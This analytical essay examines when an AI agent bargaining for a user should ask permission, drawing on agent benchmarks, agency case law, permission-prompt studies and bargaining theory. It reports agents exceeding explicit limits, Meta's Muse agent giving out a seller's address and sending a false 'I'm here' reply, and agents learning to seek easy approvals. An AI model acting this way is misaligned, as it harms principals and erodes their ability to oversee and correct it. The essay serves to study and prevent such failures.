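The matched pairs show whether the models respond to the things that should affect L. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action became irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. Most models therefore moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed best with the students overall, didn't change its rate of acting on any of the 12 pairs about stakes. These figures are rough because something else also changed in 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility.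 Without those pairs, the effect of stakes falls from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A model can also score well without responding to such differences. To show this, Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a simple program that searched for words suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A developer who tunes an agent to match people's overall answers could similarly end up with one that asks because of words like "delete" rather than details like the dog.

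The most worrying result is that every model chose to ask the user less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios again as tasks, with simulated tools that included one for asking the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways; for example, nobody suggested an action or mentioned permission in the tasks. But if a developer asks a model whether it would check with Dana before signing a no-dog lease, a "yes" is weak evidence that it will.

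This may also help reconcile the two benchmarks' results. When judging, DelegationBench's models treated a user's request almost as a hard boundary. The models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 points if the user had not asked for the action. A majority of the students would still have gone ahead in 8 of the 12 cases. AuthorizationBench tested agents carrying out tasks, and those agents crossed such boundaries in about a fifth of runs. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

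The wording of a question mattered too. When a model had asked for permission that a plain yes could grant, it went ahead after a yes in 117 of 120 cases, but when it had asked about timing, it acted on a yes only a third of the time. Dana's agent should write "May I accept $1,750 without the dog?" rather than "How would you like to handle the landlord's offer?"

Reports from users also suggest that failing to ask is the worse mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for complaints about how an agent had carried out its task, and sorted 6,623 complaints into 23 categories. Under-escalation accounted for 276 complaints (4.2%) and over-escalation for 81 (1.2%). Another 498 were about agents that had expanded the task beyond what the user wanted.

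These counts can't show how common each failure is. People post about what upsets them, so they are more likely to report a deleted database than an unnecessary question. Most of the posts also came from programming forums. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found essentially no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

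The survey is more informative about how serious each mistake is. Users rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated under-escalation as more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. A user finds out immediately if an agent asks too much, but Dana may not learn that the agent gave up permission to keep her dog until she reads the lease. She can only cancel or correct a decision she knows about, which supports treating L as larger than it looks. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they rated one incident at a time. Repeated questions may bother people far more and lead them to approve without reading.

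### Written limits

The models in DelegationBench did much better when the right choice followed from a written rule. Pochampally tested three of them on cases with explicit policies. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. The three models also chose correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer-service benchmark.

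Dana may need to do more than write down her limits. The agents in Liu's negotiations had explicit dollar limits and still exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of episodes.

The difference is probably due in part to the models. Pochampally ran the rule-following test on recent commercial models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) with a medium amount of reasoning, while Liu used open-weight models with little or no reasoning. Stronger models may keep to their limits better.

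The tasks also differ in ways that would make bargaining harder for any model. A policy question comes with the rule next to the facts and needs one decision. A negotiation can run for ten turns, during which the limit recedes into the earlier text, the principal may change it, and someone on the other side keeps offering reasons to agree. The agent also has a goal, reaching a deal, that sometimes conflicts with the rule. Even a small error rate would add up. If an agent had a 1% chance of overstepping at each turn, the chance that it did so at least once in ten turns would be

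1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10%. A test of single decisions could easily miss an error that rare.

No published result distinguishes between these explanations, though running Pochampally's three models through Liu's negotiations would help. Dana should give Liu's results more weight, because her agent will be bargaining rather than answering policy questions. Models follow explicit rules better than they infer unstated ones, so she should write her limits down. She should also have ordinary code enforce them.

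But code can only check what Dana has written. If she has left out the dog, the agent's estimate of p is her only protection, and agents ask less often when acting than their own judgments would suggest. A developer could reduce that risk by adding a check just before the agent signs. A second model, not involved in the negotiation, would read the proposed lease and Dana's messages and estimate the chance that she would object. If the estimate was above 2.5%, the software would hold the signature and send her the question.

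## Confirmation prompts and what counts as approval

Waiting to sign until Dana has been asked protects her only if her answer is a real decision. If the question on her phone doesn't mention the dog, she might tap "Accept" in a supermarket queue, and the agent would then have a record of her approving a lease she would have refused had she known.

An approval is valid only if the principal sees the actual terms and what she is giving up, knows her alternatives, and is free to refuse. Ratification already requires knowledge of the material facts, though arguably not of the alternatives. An agent that asks in advance can meet the stricter standard fairly easily because it can still find out what the alternatives are.

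Dana's approval covers only the terms she saw. If she approves $1,750 without the dog and the landlord then takes away the parking space, the agent has to ask again. She is also not really free to refuse if the agent has already told the landlord she will take the apartment, or if it treats her silence as approval.

### Two prompts for the same offer

Here is a bad way to ask Dana about the landlord's offer:

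> Great news! The landlord is offering $1,750 a month, which is $50 under your limit. Confirm now so you don't lose the apartment.
>
> [Confirm] [Remind me later]

The prompt states the rent accurately but leaves out the dog, so the comparison with her limit is misleading. It also rushes her without giving a deadline, and neither button lets her say no.

A better prompt would read:

> The landlord is offering 12 months at $1,750, but your dog could not live there. I have not replied, and I don't yet know whether he would allow the dog for more rent. May I accept $1,750 without the dog?
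>
> [Yes, accept] [No, turn it down] [Propose $1,790 with the dog]
>
> He wants an answer by 6 p.m. tomorrow. If I don't hear from you, I won't accept.

This takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. The agent could improve it further by first asking the landlord what he would charge with the dog, so Dana could choose between two real offers.

The agent writes the prompt, and it may misread the lease or make the deal sound better than it is to get approval. A developer can reduce those risks by having ordinary code copy the rent and dates from the draft lease, and by showing the pet clause in the landlord's own words.

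### What each kind of approval covers

An app can ask the user to approve one action, a whole plan or a category of actions, or it can offer a standing permission such as "always allow". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes such settings for Claude. A user might always let Claude read her calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

| Approval | Example | What it authorizes |
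|---|---|---|
| One action | "Yes, accept $1,750 without the dog" | That lease, on those terms, once |
| A plan | "Open at $1,700 with the dog, go up to $1,800, then sign" | The listed steps, while events follow the plan |
| A category | "Spending money: ask. Sending messages: allow" | Or forbids, or sends back to her, every action of that kind |
| Standing permission | "Always allow" on a message to the landlord | Later actions of the same kind, until she withdraws it |

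(A category rule set to "allow" is itself a standing permission. The difference is that Dana writes the rule in advance, whereas an "always allow" button usually appears when she is trying to get one particular thing done.)

The broader the approval, the more Dana depends on software to recognize what falls outside it. If the landlord brings up the dog halfway through an approved plan, the agent has to notice that the plan doesn't cover this. A category rule works only if the software puts each action in the right category. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 software tools by their consequences and then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Many of the tools were deliberately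 difficult cases, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

Categories can also overlap, which matters a lot in bargaining because an agent usually accepts an offer by sending a message. If Dana always allows messages to the landlord, she may think she has authorized only correspondence, but the agent can now also send "yes, we'll take it" without asking her.

### The keyboard sale

Something very similar happened to Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto. In late September 2026, he let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment, and it arranged a pickup without his knowledge. One of the listings was for a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard.

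Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that a buyer named Usman asked on a Saturday whether the keyboard was still available. He got an immediate yes, agreed a price and received Robb's address. He said he would come between 8 and 10 p.m., according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. He arrived at about 9:15 with his wife and daughter. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. At 9:38 Usman left and gave Robb a negative rating. About an hour later, Muse sent him an apology in Robb's name, with the excuse that Robb had been tied up. Robb learned of this late that night.

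Reports disagree about the price. NDTV Profit, working from Robb's screenshots, gives CA$15 as the listing price. Daily Pakistan reports that Muse agreed to $10, which would fit Robb's complaint about a "lowball price". Mint gives $600, which does not fit that complaint, though it also mentions an error in how the price was displayed. The most detailed account, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), gives no price. So the CA$15 listing is reasonably well supported, but the agreed price is not.

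In Meta's first response, David Singleton of the Muse team said that in earlier reports of this kind the company had found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech account, reports that Robb went through the records with Meta's team and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" over a one-time permission when Muse asked to send messages to Marketplace buyers. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered himself. But he had expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer. Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy controls, and it promised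 to make the permission prompt clearer.

### Had Robb authorized the sale?

There is a decent case that he had. He had put the keyboard up for sale, asked Muse to handle the listings and entered a pickup address, which a buyer collecting the keyboard would need. Under the Restatement's test, his unspoken expectation that Muse would check with him doesn't count. If Usman had offered the full asking price, an agent could reasonably have believed that Robb wanted it to accept.

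The case is much weaker for a lower price. Robb had permanently approved sending messages, but that does not show how much of a discount he would accept. The rule in *Ireland v Livingston* is a poor fit here, because Meta wrote the prompt and Robb only pressed a button. It seems unfair to let the agent's side benefit from its own vague wording, especially since Muse could have messaged him in seconds.

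The likeliest answer is that Robb had authorized the routine messages, perhaps including the address, but not a discounted sale. He had certainly not authorized Muse to tell a stranger that he was at home when nobody had checked. (Whether he owed Usman the keyboard is a separate question. Usman thought he was dealing with Robb himself, so he might have had a claim. The two made up, and according to SMARTmania he came back and bought something else.)

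Muse's explanation supports this reading, though a model's account of why it acted is weak evidence of the cause. *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language column that draws on the Guardian, says Muse told Robb that it had treated separate approvals of the pickup address and of automatic replies as permission to give buyers the address. Muse also said it had never asked for his consent.

Two other mistakes did not depend on unclear permissions, so better consent screens would not have prevented them. Muse seemingly told a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press as an error. After Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, he had friends test it, and it reportedly gave the address to five more people. Yan mentions a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting"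 and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Enforcing a limit like Robb's minimum price requires code that blocks any message that violates it.

### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Robb's trouble came from a permission he granted in passing. In August 2026, Yan tested whether people do better when they write their own rules beforehand. The participants, 113 American adults who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and the evening afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

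One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

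| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| "Yes" when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected against overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than the group asked to approve every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the screened group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions still went ahead in every group.

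The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group said yes so often. People who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked about it, so those who were asked may have been more willing to approve. But that can't explain most of the gap, because even counting the blocked actions, 60% of this group's overreach went through, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

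The word "overreach" may also make the result look worse than it is. No real money was at stake, and the prompts stated plainly what the assistant would do, including any amount of money involved, without recommending approval. Someone who reads that travel insurance costs $12 and says yes has authorized the purchase in the ordinary sense, even if the original task didn't include it.

Still, only 32% of those asked to approve every action said yes to the lounge pass, compared with 61% of the rule-writers who were asked about it. If the way an app organizes its permissions can change answers that much, a yes is a less reliable sign of what people want than developers might assume. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

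### Prompts that people stop reading

If Dana answers dozens of similar questions and nearly always says yes, she may start to tap the button before reading, which psychologists call habituation. Suppose her agent asks 50 questions during the apartment search and only the one about the dog deserves a no. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 49 times out of 50, and her 100% approval rate will look like satisfaction to the developer. Her answers would also be poor training data.

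Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task needs dozens of actions, but Yan's experiment shows little sign of this. The people who answered the most questions blocked the most overreach, even though they spent about 8 seconds on each question, compared with 12 in the screened group.

But the session took only about 11 minutes, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, which is frequent enough to keep people alert. In ordinary use, bad requests would be much rarer and the questions would continue for months. The experiment is decent evidence that people can handle 18 questions in a row, but it gives almost no evidence of how they would respond after hundreds of them.

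### Fewer and larger questions

Anthropic's response in Claude Code, its programming agent, is Plan Mode. Claude shows the user everything it intends to do, instead of asking about each step. The user can edit the plan before approving it and can interrupt later. Anthropic says users tend to want a say mostly in the overall strategy, though it gives no figures.

Dana's agent might propose a plan to open at $1,700 for a lease that allows the dog, go up to $1,800, and ask her before accepting any lease that doesn't allow it. She can read the plan once, when she isn't busy. A single, broader question also lets her judge the lease as a whole, instead of agreeing to the rent, a delay and the loss of the parking space one at a time.

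The main objection is that a large question can hide a small clause. Suppose Dana reads each of 20 short prompts with a probability of only 30%, but would read a single long one with a probability of 80%. Her chance of missing the dog falls from 70% to 20%. If the long prompt lists 15 terms, though, and even a careful reading gives her only a 50% chance of noticing the pet clause, the chance that she misses it is

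1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

and most of the benefit is gone. (These figures are invented, but the effect is familiar to anyone who has accepted terms of service.) A careless yes also does more damage when it covers the whole lease. The agent can recover much of the benefit by putting the concession in the first line, as the better prompt above does.

Another weakness of plans is that Dana approves them before she knows what the landlord will say. Anthropic concedes that agents often run into things their plan didn't cover, and says it trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations rather than assume. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude asked the extra questions at the right moments.

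On balance, the agent should combine terms that trade off against each other into one question, and still ask separately before it signs anything the plan did not clearly allow. Routine messages need no approval, as long as the software does not treat an acceptance as routine. Robb could have kept his "Allow Always" setting for "Yep still available!" and been much better off if the agent had asked him a single question that evening, whether to sell at the offered price, give Usman the address and expect him between 8 and 10.

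## Inferring authority from past approvals

After its principal has approved enough requests, an agent may infer that it can stop asking. Suppose Dana's agent brings her 20 offers at rents between $1,800 and $1,850, all for apartments that allow the dog. She approves every one, but each time another applicant gets the lease. Then a landlord offers a dog-friendly apartment at $1,840 while she is asleep. The agent has good reason to think she would accept, but her instruction to ask about rents above $1,800 still stands.

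### Authority by acquiescence

Courts sometimes infer an agent's authority from what the principal has accepted without objection. The leading English case is Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead (1968). Richards was chairman of Brayhead, a holding company. The board had never appointed him managing director, but he acted as one, and he often committed the company to contracts and told the board afterwards. In May 1965 he signed letters promising that Brayhead would cover any losses Lord Suirdale suffered from supporting Perdio, a struggling electronics company that Brayhead was taking over. Suirdale had guaranteed a £50,000 bank loan to Perdio and, relying on the letters, lent it about £45,000 more. Perdio failed, and Brayhead argued that Richards had no authority to sign.

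The Court of Appeal held that the letters bound Brayhead. Richards had no express authority, and the office of chairman did not carry this power. But Lord Denning held that the board had given him implied actual authority by acquiescing for many months while he ran the company this way. The Federal Court of Australia's *Cambridge Gulf Holdings NL v CLC Corporation* later followed the decision in a dispute over another executive chairman.

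Jessep disputes this reasoning in *Directors' Authority and the Rule in Turquand's Case*, a student case note written soon after the decision. He argues that the board had given Richards only apparent authority, as the trial judge had found. In his view, implied authority supplements an express grant, and Brayhead's board had made none. He cites an earlier case with similar facts, in which Lord Justice Diplock said that actual authority requires more than "silent acquiescence". The directors must communicate their consent to each other and to the agent, though they may do so by conduct.

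Diplock had also said that "the course of business between the parties" helps to determine what they agreed, and the Court of Appeal relied on that remark, according to extracts from the judgments on TaxTMI (1967). The court's view seems reasonable as long as the board knew what Richards was doing, because people often express their wishes by how they respond to a report.

Brayhead's board had accepted Richards's practice of acting first and reporting later. This matters for Dana's agent because Dana has never accepted that practice. She has said yes 20 times, but her agent had asked her first each time.

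In *Bronson's Executor v. Chappell*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the acts a principal has accepted without objection determine how far the agent's authority extends, as well as whether it exists. The commitments in Richards's letters were large and risky, but he had made large deals before, including one to support the same electronics company.

### Prediction, permission and habit

Dana's 20 approvals may be evidence that she would agree to $1,840. They may also amount to permission to stop asking, or they may show only that she is used to tapping "yes".

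Even if the agent predicts that Dana would like the lease, it doesn't have her permission to sign it. The American Law Institute's test depends on what Dana has communicated, and she has told the agent to ask her about anything above $1,800.

Some evidence suggests that people separate the two in practice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, describes "delegation regret". Participants generally rated the agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without authorization, especially when it handled email. Some were surprised that it had saved a schedule file to their directory without telling them. A program that learned only from their ratings of the results would not have detected this regret.

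Prediction has a larger role when the mandate doesn't cover a concession. Suppose Dana has never mentioned the $40 key deposit that most landlords charge, but has approved it 20 times. The agent could reasonably conclude that she wants it to stop asking. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "consent inference problem", the question of whether a user has implicitly consented when a robot infers what they want and acts unasked.

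A prediction can probably amount to permission only if Dana's own words or conduct give the agent grounds to believe that she would want it to *go ahead without asking*. "You don't need to check these with me" is excellent evidence of this, and an irritated "obviously, yes" is decent evidence. A plain yes is weak evidence, because Dana would give the same answer if she wanted the agent to ask every time. If she stopped reading after the fifth offer, the other 15 approvals are almost no evidence of what she wants.

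### How many approvals are enough?

Even as a basis for prediction, 20 approvals are weaker than they look. If Dana would refuse a fraction r of such offers, the chance that she approves n in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives what statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 approvals out of 20, the upper bound on the chance of refusal is about 14%. If an unwanted lease would cost Dana $1,800, a 14% chance of refusal means that signing without asking would cost her about $250 on average, while asking costs $45.

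With those costs, the agent should ask unless the chance of a refusal is at most 2.5%, and it needs 119 approvals in a row to show that. If Dana could cancel the lease for $200, the threshold would be 22.5%, and 12 approvals in a row would be enough. The agent needs more approvals if she approves three in ten offers unread, because she would have approved those whatever they contained. The chance of n approvals in a row is then (1 − 0.7r)ⁿ, where r is the chance that she refuses an offer she reads.

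| Acceptable chance of refusal | Approvals needed if she reads every offer | If she approves three in ten unread |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 12 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 170 |

If Dana reads every offer but refuses one, the agent needs 188 answers, instead of 119, to reach the 2.5% threshold.

The agent could instead use its best estimate of the refusal rate rather than a pessimistic bound. If it starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, its average estimate after n approvals in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is about 4.5% after 20 approvals and 2.5% after 38. This is reasonable for a single decision, but less so for deciding whether to stop asking altogether, because the agent would then get no more answers that could correct a wrong estimate.

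Both calculations assume that the offers are alike, that Dana's answers are independent and that her preferences don't change. Her answers aren't independent if she received the 20 offers in four batches and approved each batch with one tap. She may then have made only four independent decisions, which would raise the upper bound to 53%.

The requirement that past cases be similar is even harder to meet. All 20 offers allowed the dog, so they provide no evidence about the $1,750 lease, which does not. Hardly anyone will ever consider 119 comparable leases. An agent that buys groceries might collect that many approvals in a few months, but for a decision as rare as a lease, past approvals alone will almost never show that the agent can safely stop asking.

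### Why a long record can mislead

Dana's record covers only the offers her agent chose to show her. If the agent rejected every ground-floor apartment itself, her 20 approvals are no evidence of whether she would accept one or whether the agent was right to reject them.

Approvals of small concessions are a poor basis for making large ones. A hundred approved $20 purchases may justify another $20 purchase, but they do not justify a lease. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone only when it is sufficiently likely to be within its authority, and that the required probability never fall as the action becomes more serious. The rule for when to ask has the same effect, because the agent may accept only a smaller chance of refusal when a mistake would be worse.

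An outsider may still be able to rely on such a history. In Ciban v Citco (2020), a businessman named Byington secretly owned a company and let an associate pass on instructions to its director. Over two years, the director issued four powers of attorney this way. The associate then requested a fifth, for a sale of the company's land, without telling Byington. The Privy Council held that the director could rely on the associate's apparent authority. If Dana lets her agent exceed its threshold with the same landlord several times, she risks the landlord being able to rely on the agent's apparent authority to do so again.

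Preferences also change, and the principal may forget to tell the agent. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 1990), a church had hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. On earlier jobs it had let him hire his brother Sam as a helper. This time the church elders decided that any helper should be a particular other man, but nobody told Bill he had to hire that man. Bill hired Sam, who fell from a ladder and broke his arm. The court held that Bill had implied authority to hire his brother, so Sam was an employee for workers' compensation purposes.

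The decision is fair to Bill, who had done what the church had always allowed. But it also means Dana could be bound by an old practice she no longer likes. An agent that can reach her in seconds should check now and then that its understanding is still correct.

The agent may also change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a new model, prompt, tool or memory can change how an agent behaves. If Dana's app switches to another model, her 20 approvals concern offers that the old model selected and described. The new model may overlook a pet clause that the old one would have caught.

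A developer can make all this worse by rewarding the agent for working without interruption. If each approval brings the agent closer to independence, training will favor questions that Dana is sure to answer yes. The agent could ask her about 119 leases at $1,700 with the dog and pass the statistical test without learning anything useful. It could also learn to make concessions sound necessary. These incentives could produce both behaviors even if the agent has no intention of deceiving her.

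### Programs that predict permissions

Researchers were predicting people's permission decisions on smartphones before AI agents came into wide use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier systems could handle only a limited set of known data types. Notable systems for older digital assistants covered just 15. An AI agent may encounter a kind of request that nobody anticipated, so Wu and colleagues used a language model, which can predict decisions on unfamiliar requests without retraining.

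About 200 Americans trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with various tools. For each item, they could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. A program then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from the decisions of people with similar histories.

The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, about 16 percentage points better than always predicting "share", which would have been right 69% of the time. Even a short history helped, raising accuracy from 66.9% with no past decisions to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but users would have had to decide the other 74% of requests themselves.

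When the program predicted a yes, it was wrong 7.2% of the time, which is the figure that matters most for Dana. If her agent did equally well, it could sign a lease that she can cancel for $200, but its error rate would be nearly three times too high for the lease that could cost her $1,800. Accuracy varied a lot between people. The program made no mistakes for 12.7% of users, but it was right only 49% of the time for one person whose preferences differed sharply between areas of life.

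A bigger limitation is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the program only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out answers that the assistant should ask again next time, which on average made up more than half of participants' answers. The program therefore never had to recognize when someone wanted to keep the decision, which an agent must do before it stops asking.

Past approvals may also be bad decisions, and an agent that learns from Dana's approvals will learn from her careless ones too. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data it requested, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), a study from ETH Zurich, found a related trade-off using 14,682 decisions about smartphone permissions. Language models agreed with people more often when the models took account of each person's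 stated privacy preferences, but following those preferences strictly could be less safe, because people tend to allow too much.

A model that agrees with past decisions may also apply them inconsistently. In tests by Pochampally, rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. Whether an agent concludes that it has Dana's permission could therefore depend on how its developer phrased the question.

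Other systems reuse an approval instead of predicting the next one. Yan describes Janus, which includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. In an evaluation with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not necessarily suit a later one. Conleash reuses an approval only within specified limits on the tool and the details of the action. Conleash's narrower approach seems better for bargaining, where changing one term can make a familiar offer unacceptable.

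### Asking for wider authority

The agent can avoid many of these problems by using the record as a reason to suggest a change. After 20 approvals, it could write to Dana:

> You have said yes to all 20 leases I brought you between $1,800 and $1,850, each with the dog allowed. May I sign a lease like these at up to $1,850 without asking? This would last 30 days. I would still ask you about any lease without the dog.
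>
> [Yes, for 30 days] [No, keep asking]

If Dana agrees, she changes her mandate, and the agent can sign at $1,840 while she sleeps. It no longer has to infer her permission from 119 approvals. But a careless yes would cover every such lease for a month, so the new permission still needs limits.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a more formal version for professional work. An agent at first only observes. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then does work that a person approves before it takes effect, and may eventually act alone under monitoring. It advances separately for each skill. To advance, the share of its outputs that need correction must be low and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must record their approval. If quality drops, the system demotes the agent automatically.

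Requiring both good results and a person's approval is sensible, but the rule about improvement, taken literally, would prevent an agent that never needed a correction from advancing, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, also report only a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge. The pilot measured the quality of outputs and did not test whether the promotion rules lead to safe decisions.

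An agent's good record should never remove every limit on its authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would let that authority expand only up to a ceiling the principal has declared. For Dana, that ceiling would include her hard limit of $1,950 and a rule that the agent may not give up the dog without asking. The agent shouldn't suggest removing either just because she has approved many other leases.

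Permissions should also expire. Dana's could end after 30 days, after one signed lease, or when her app changes models, whichever comes first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions when it behaves suspiciously, along with any it has passed on to other agents. A milder version would suit Dana. If she turns down a lease at $1,845, the agent should go back to asking her about any lease above $1,800 until she says otherwise.

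For frequent decisions, the agent can keep asking about a random sample. Suppose it still asks about one in ten grocery substitutions, and Dana's tastes change so that she would now refuse half of them. Each substitution then has a 5% chance of revealing the change, so the agent would find out after 20 substitutions on average. That delay is acceptable for groceries but much too long for leases, where an expiry date on the authority is more useful. Ordinary code should choose the sample, so that the agent can't pick questions that Dana is sure to approve.

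Weber and Taneja also recommend planting occasional test cases to check that the reviewer is still paying attention. Dana's app could show her an invented lease that bans dogs and tell her immediately afterwards that it was a test. She should agree to such tests beforehand, because otherwise the app would be deceiving her. If she approves the invented lease, the agent should stop treating her recent approvals as evidence of what she wants.

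## Telling the other side that one's authority is limited

Limits on an agent's authority protect the principal from the agent, but they can also help the agent bargain. If the landlord asks for $1,850 and Dana's agent replies that it would have to ask her, he may prefer to lower the rent to an amount the agent can accept today.

### Tied hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of this effect. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so the buyer makes this one true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, he can only take $16,000 or keep the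 house.

An agent can have the same effect without a bet. Schelling imagines a board of directors that authorizes its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for several months. This limit helps the agent, because the seller gains nothing by pressing someone who can't give in.

This works only if the seller believes the limit is real, so the buyer usually has to be able to show it to him. The limit must also be hard to undo. In the example of the bet, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. Finally, the seller must not have already committed himself to an incompatible price, say $19,000, because then there is no sale.

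The landlord can easily get around Dana's limit by telling the agent to ask her. The directors were out of reach for months, but Dana can answer a text in a minute. To get Schelling's effect, she would have to cap the agent at, say, $1,750 and really be unreachable until after the landlord needs an answer.

That would be a gamble. Suppose ordinary bargaining would get her a rent of e, and that the landlord accepts her cap k with probability s and otherwise rents to someone else. Measured against her hard limit of $1,950, tying the agent's hands pays only if

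s > ($1,950 − e) ÷ ($1,950 − k)

If she would otherwise get the apartment for $1,780, a cap of $1,750 is worthwhile only if the landlord is more than 85% likely to accept it. If she would otherwise pay $1,900, a 25% chance is enough. The tactic therefore suits people who expect to bargain badly and can bear to lose the apartment.

Schelling also thought a commitment usually needs a reason, because the other side will ask why a limit of $2.07 could not be $2.02. A landlord may well wonder why Dana's limit is $1,750 rather than $1,760, but a rule that the dog must stay is easier to believe. The rule could also keep the dog out of the negotiation, since a representative without instructions on a subject can't trade it away under pressure.

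### When a group must approve

*Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) shows a related effect in groups that must ratify what their negotiator agrees to. Such a group can win a larger share of the gains by requiring a supermajority to approve the deal, but it then risks letting a minority block an agreement that would have benefited the group.

Suppose Dana is renting a house with two friends, and the highest total rents the three would accept are $1,950, $1,850 and $1,750. The landlord can get $1,850 if two votes are enough, but only $1,750 if all three must agree. But if he needs at least $1,800, the stricter rule prevents a deal that two of the three would have accepted. *Group bargaining*, a more recent paper by Sethi and Yoo, also finds in its model that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on the group's size.

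These results are of little use to Dana when she rents alone, because the gain comes from a group giving a veto to its most demanding members. Requiring her approval does not by itself make her harder to satisfy.

### "I'll have to ask my manager"

Car salespeople are known for a cruder use of limited authority. The salesperson agrees on a price, goes into a back room, and returns to say the manager wants another $400. By then the customer has spent two hours at the dealership and started to think of the car as hers, so she may pay.

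The standard defense is to ask at the start what the other person can agree to without approval. If the salesperson still brings in the manager later, the customer can insist that the price is open for both of them and return to the floor mats. She can also ask to speak to the manager, or ask whether the salesperson will recommend the deal as it stands.

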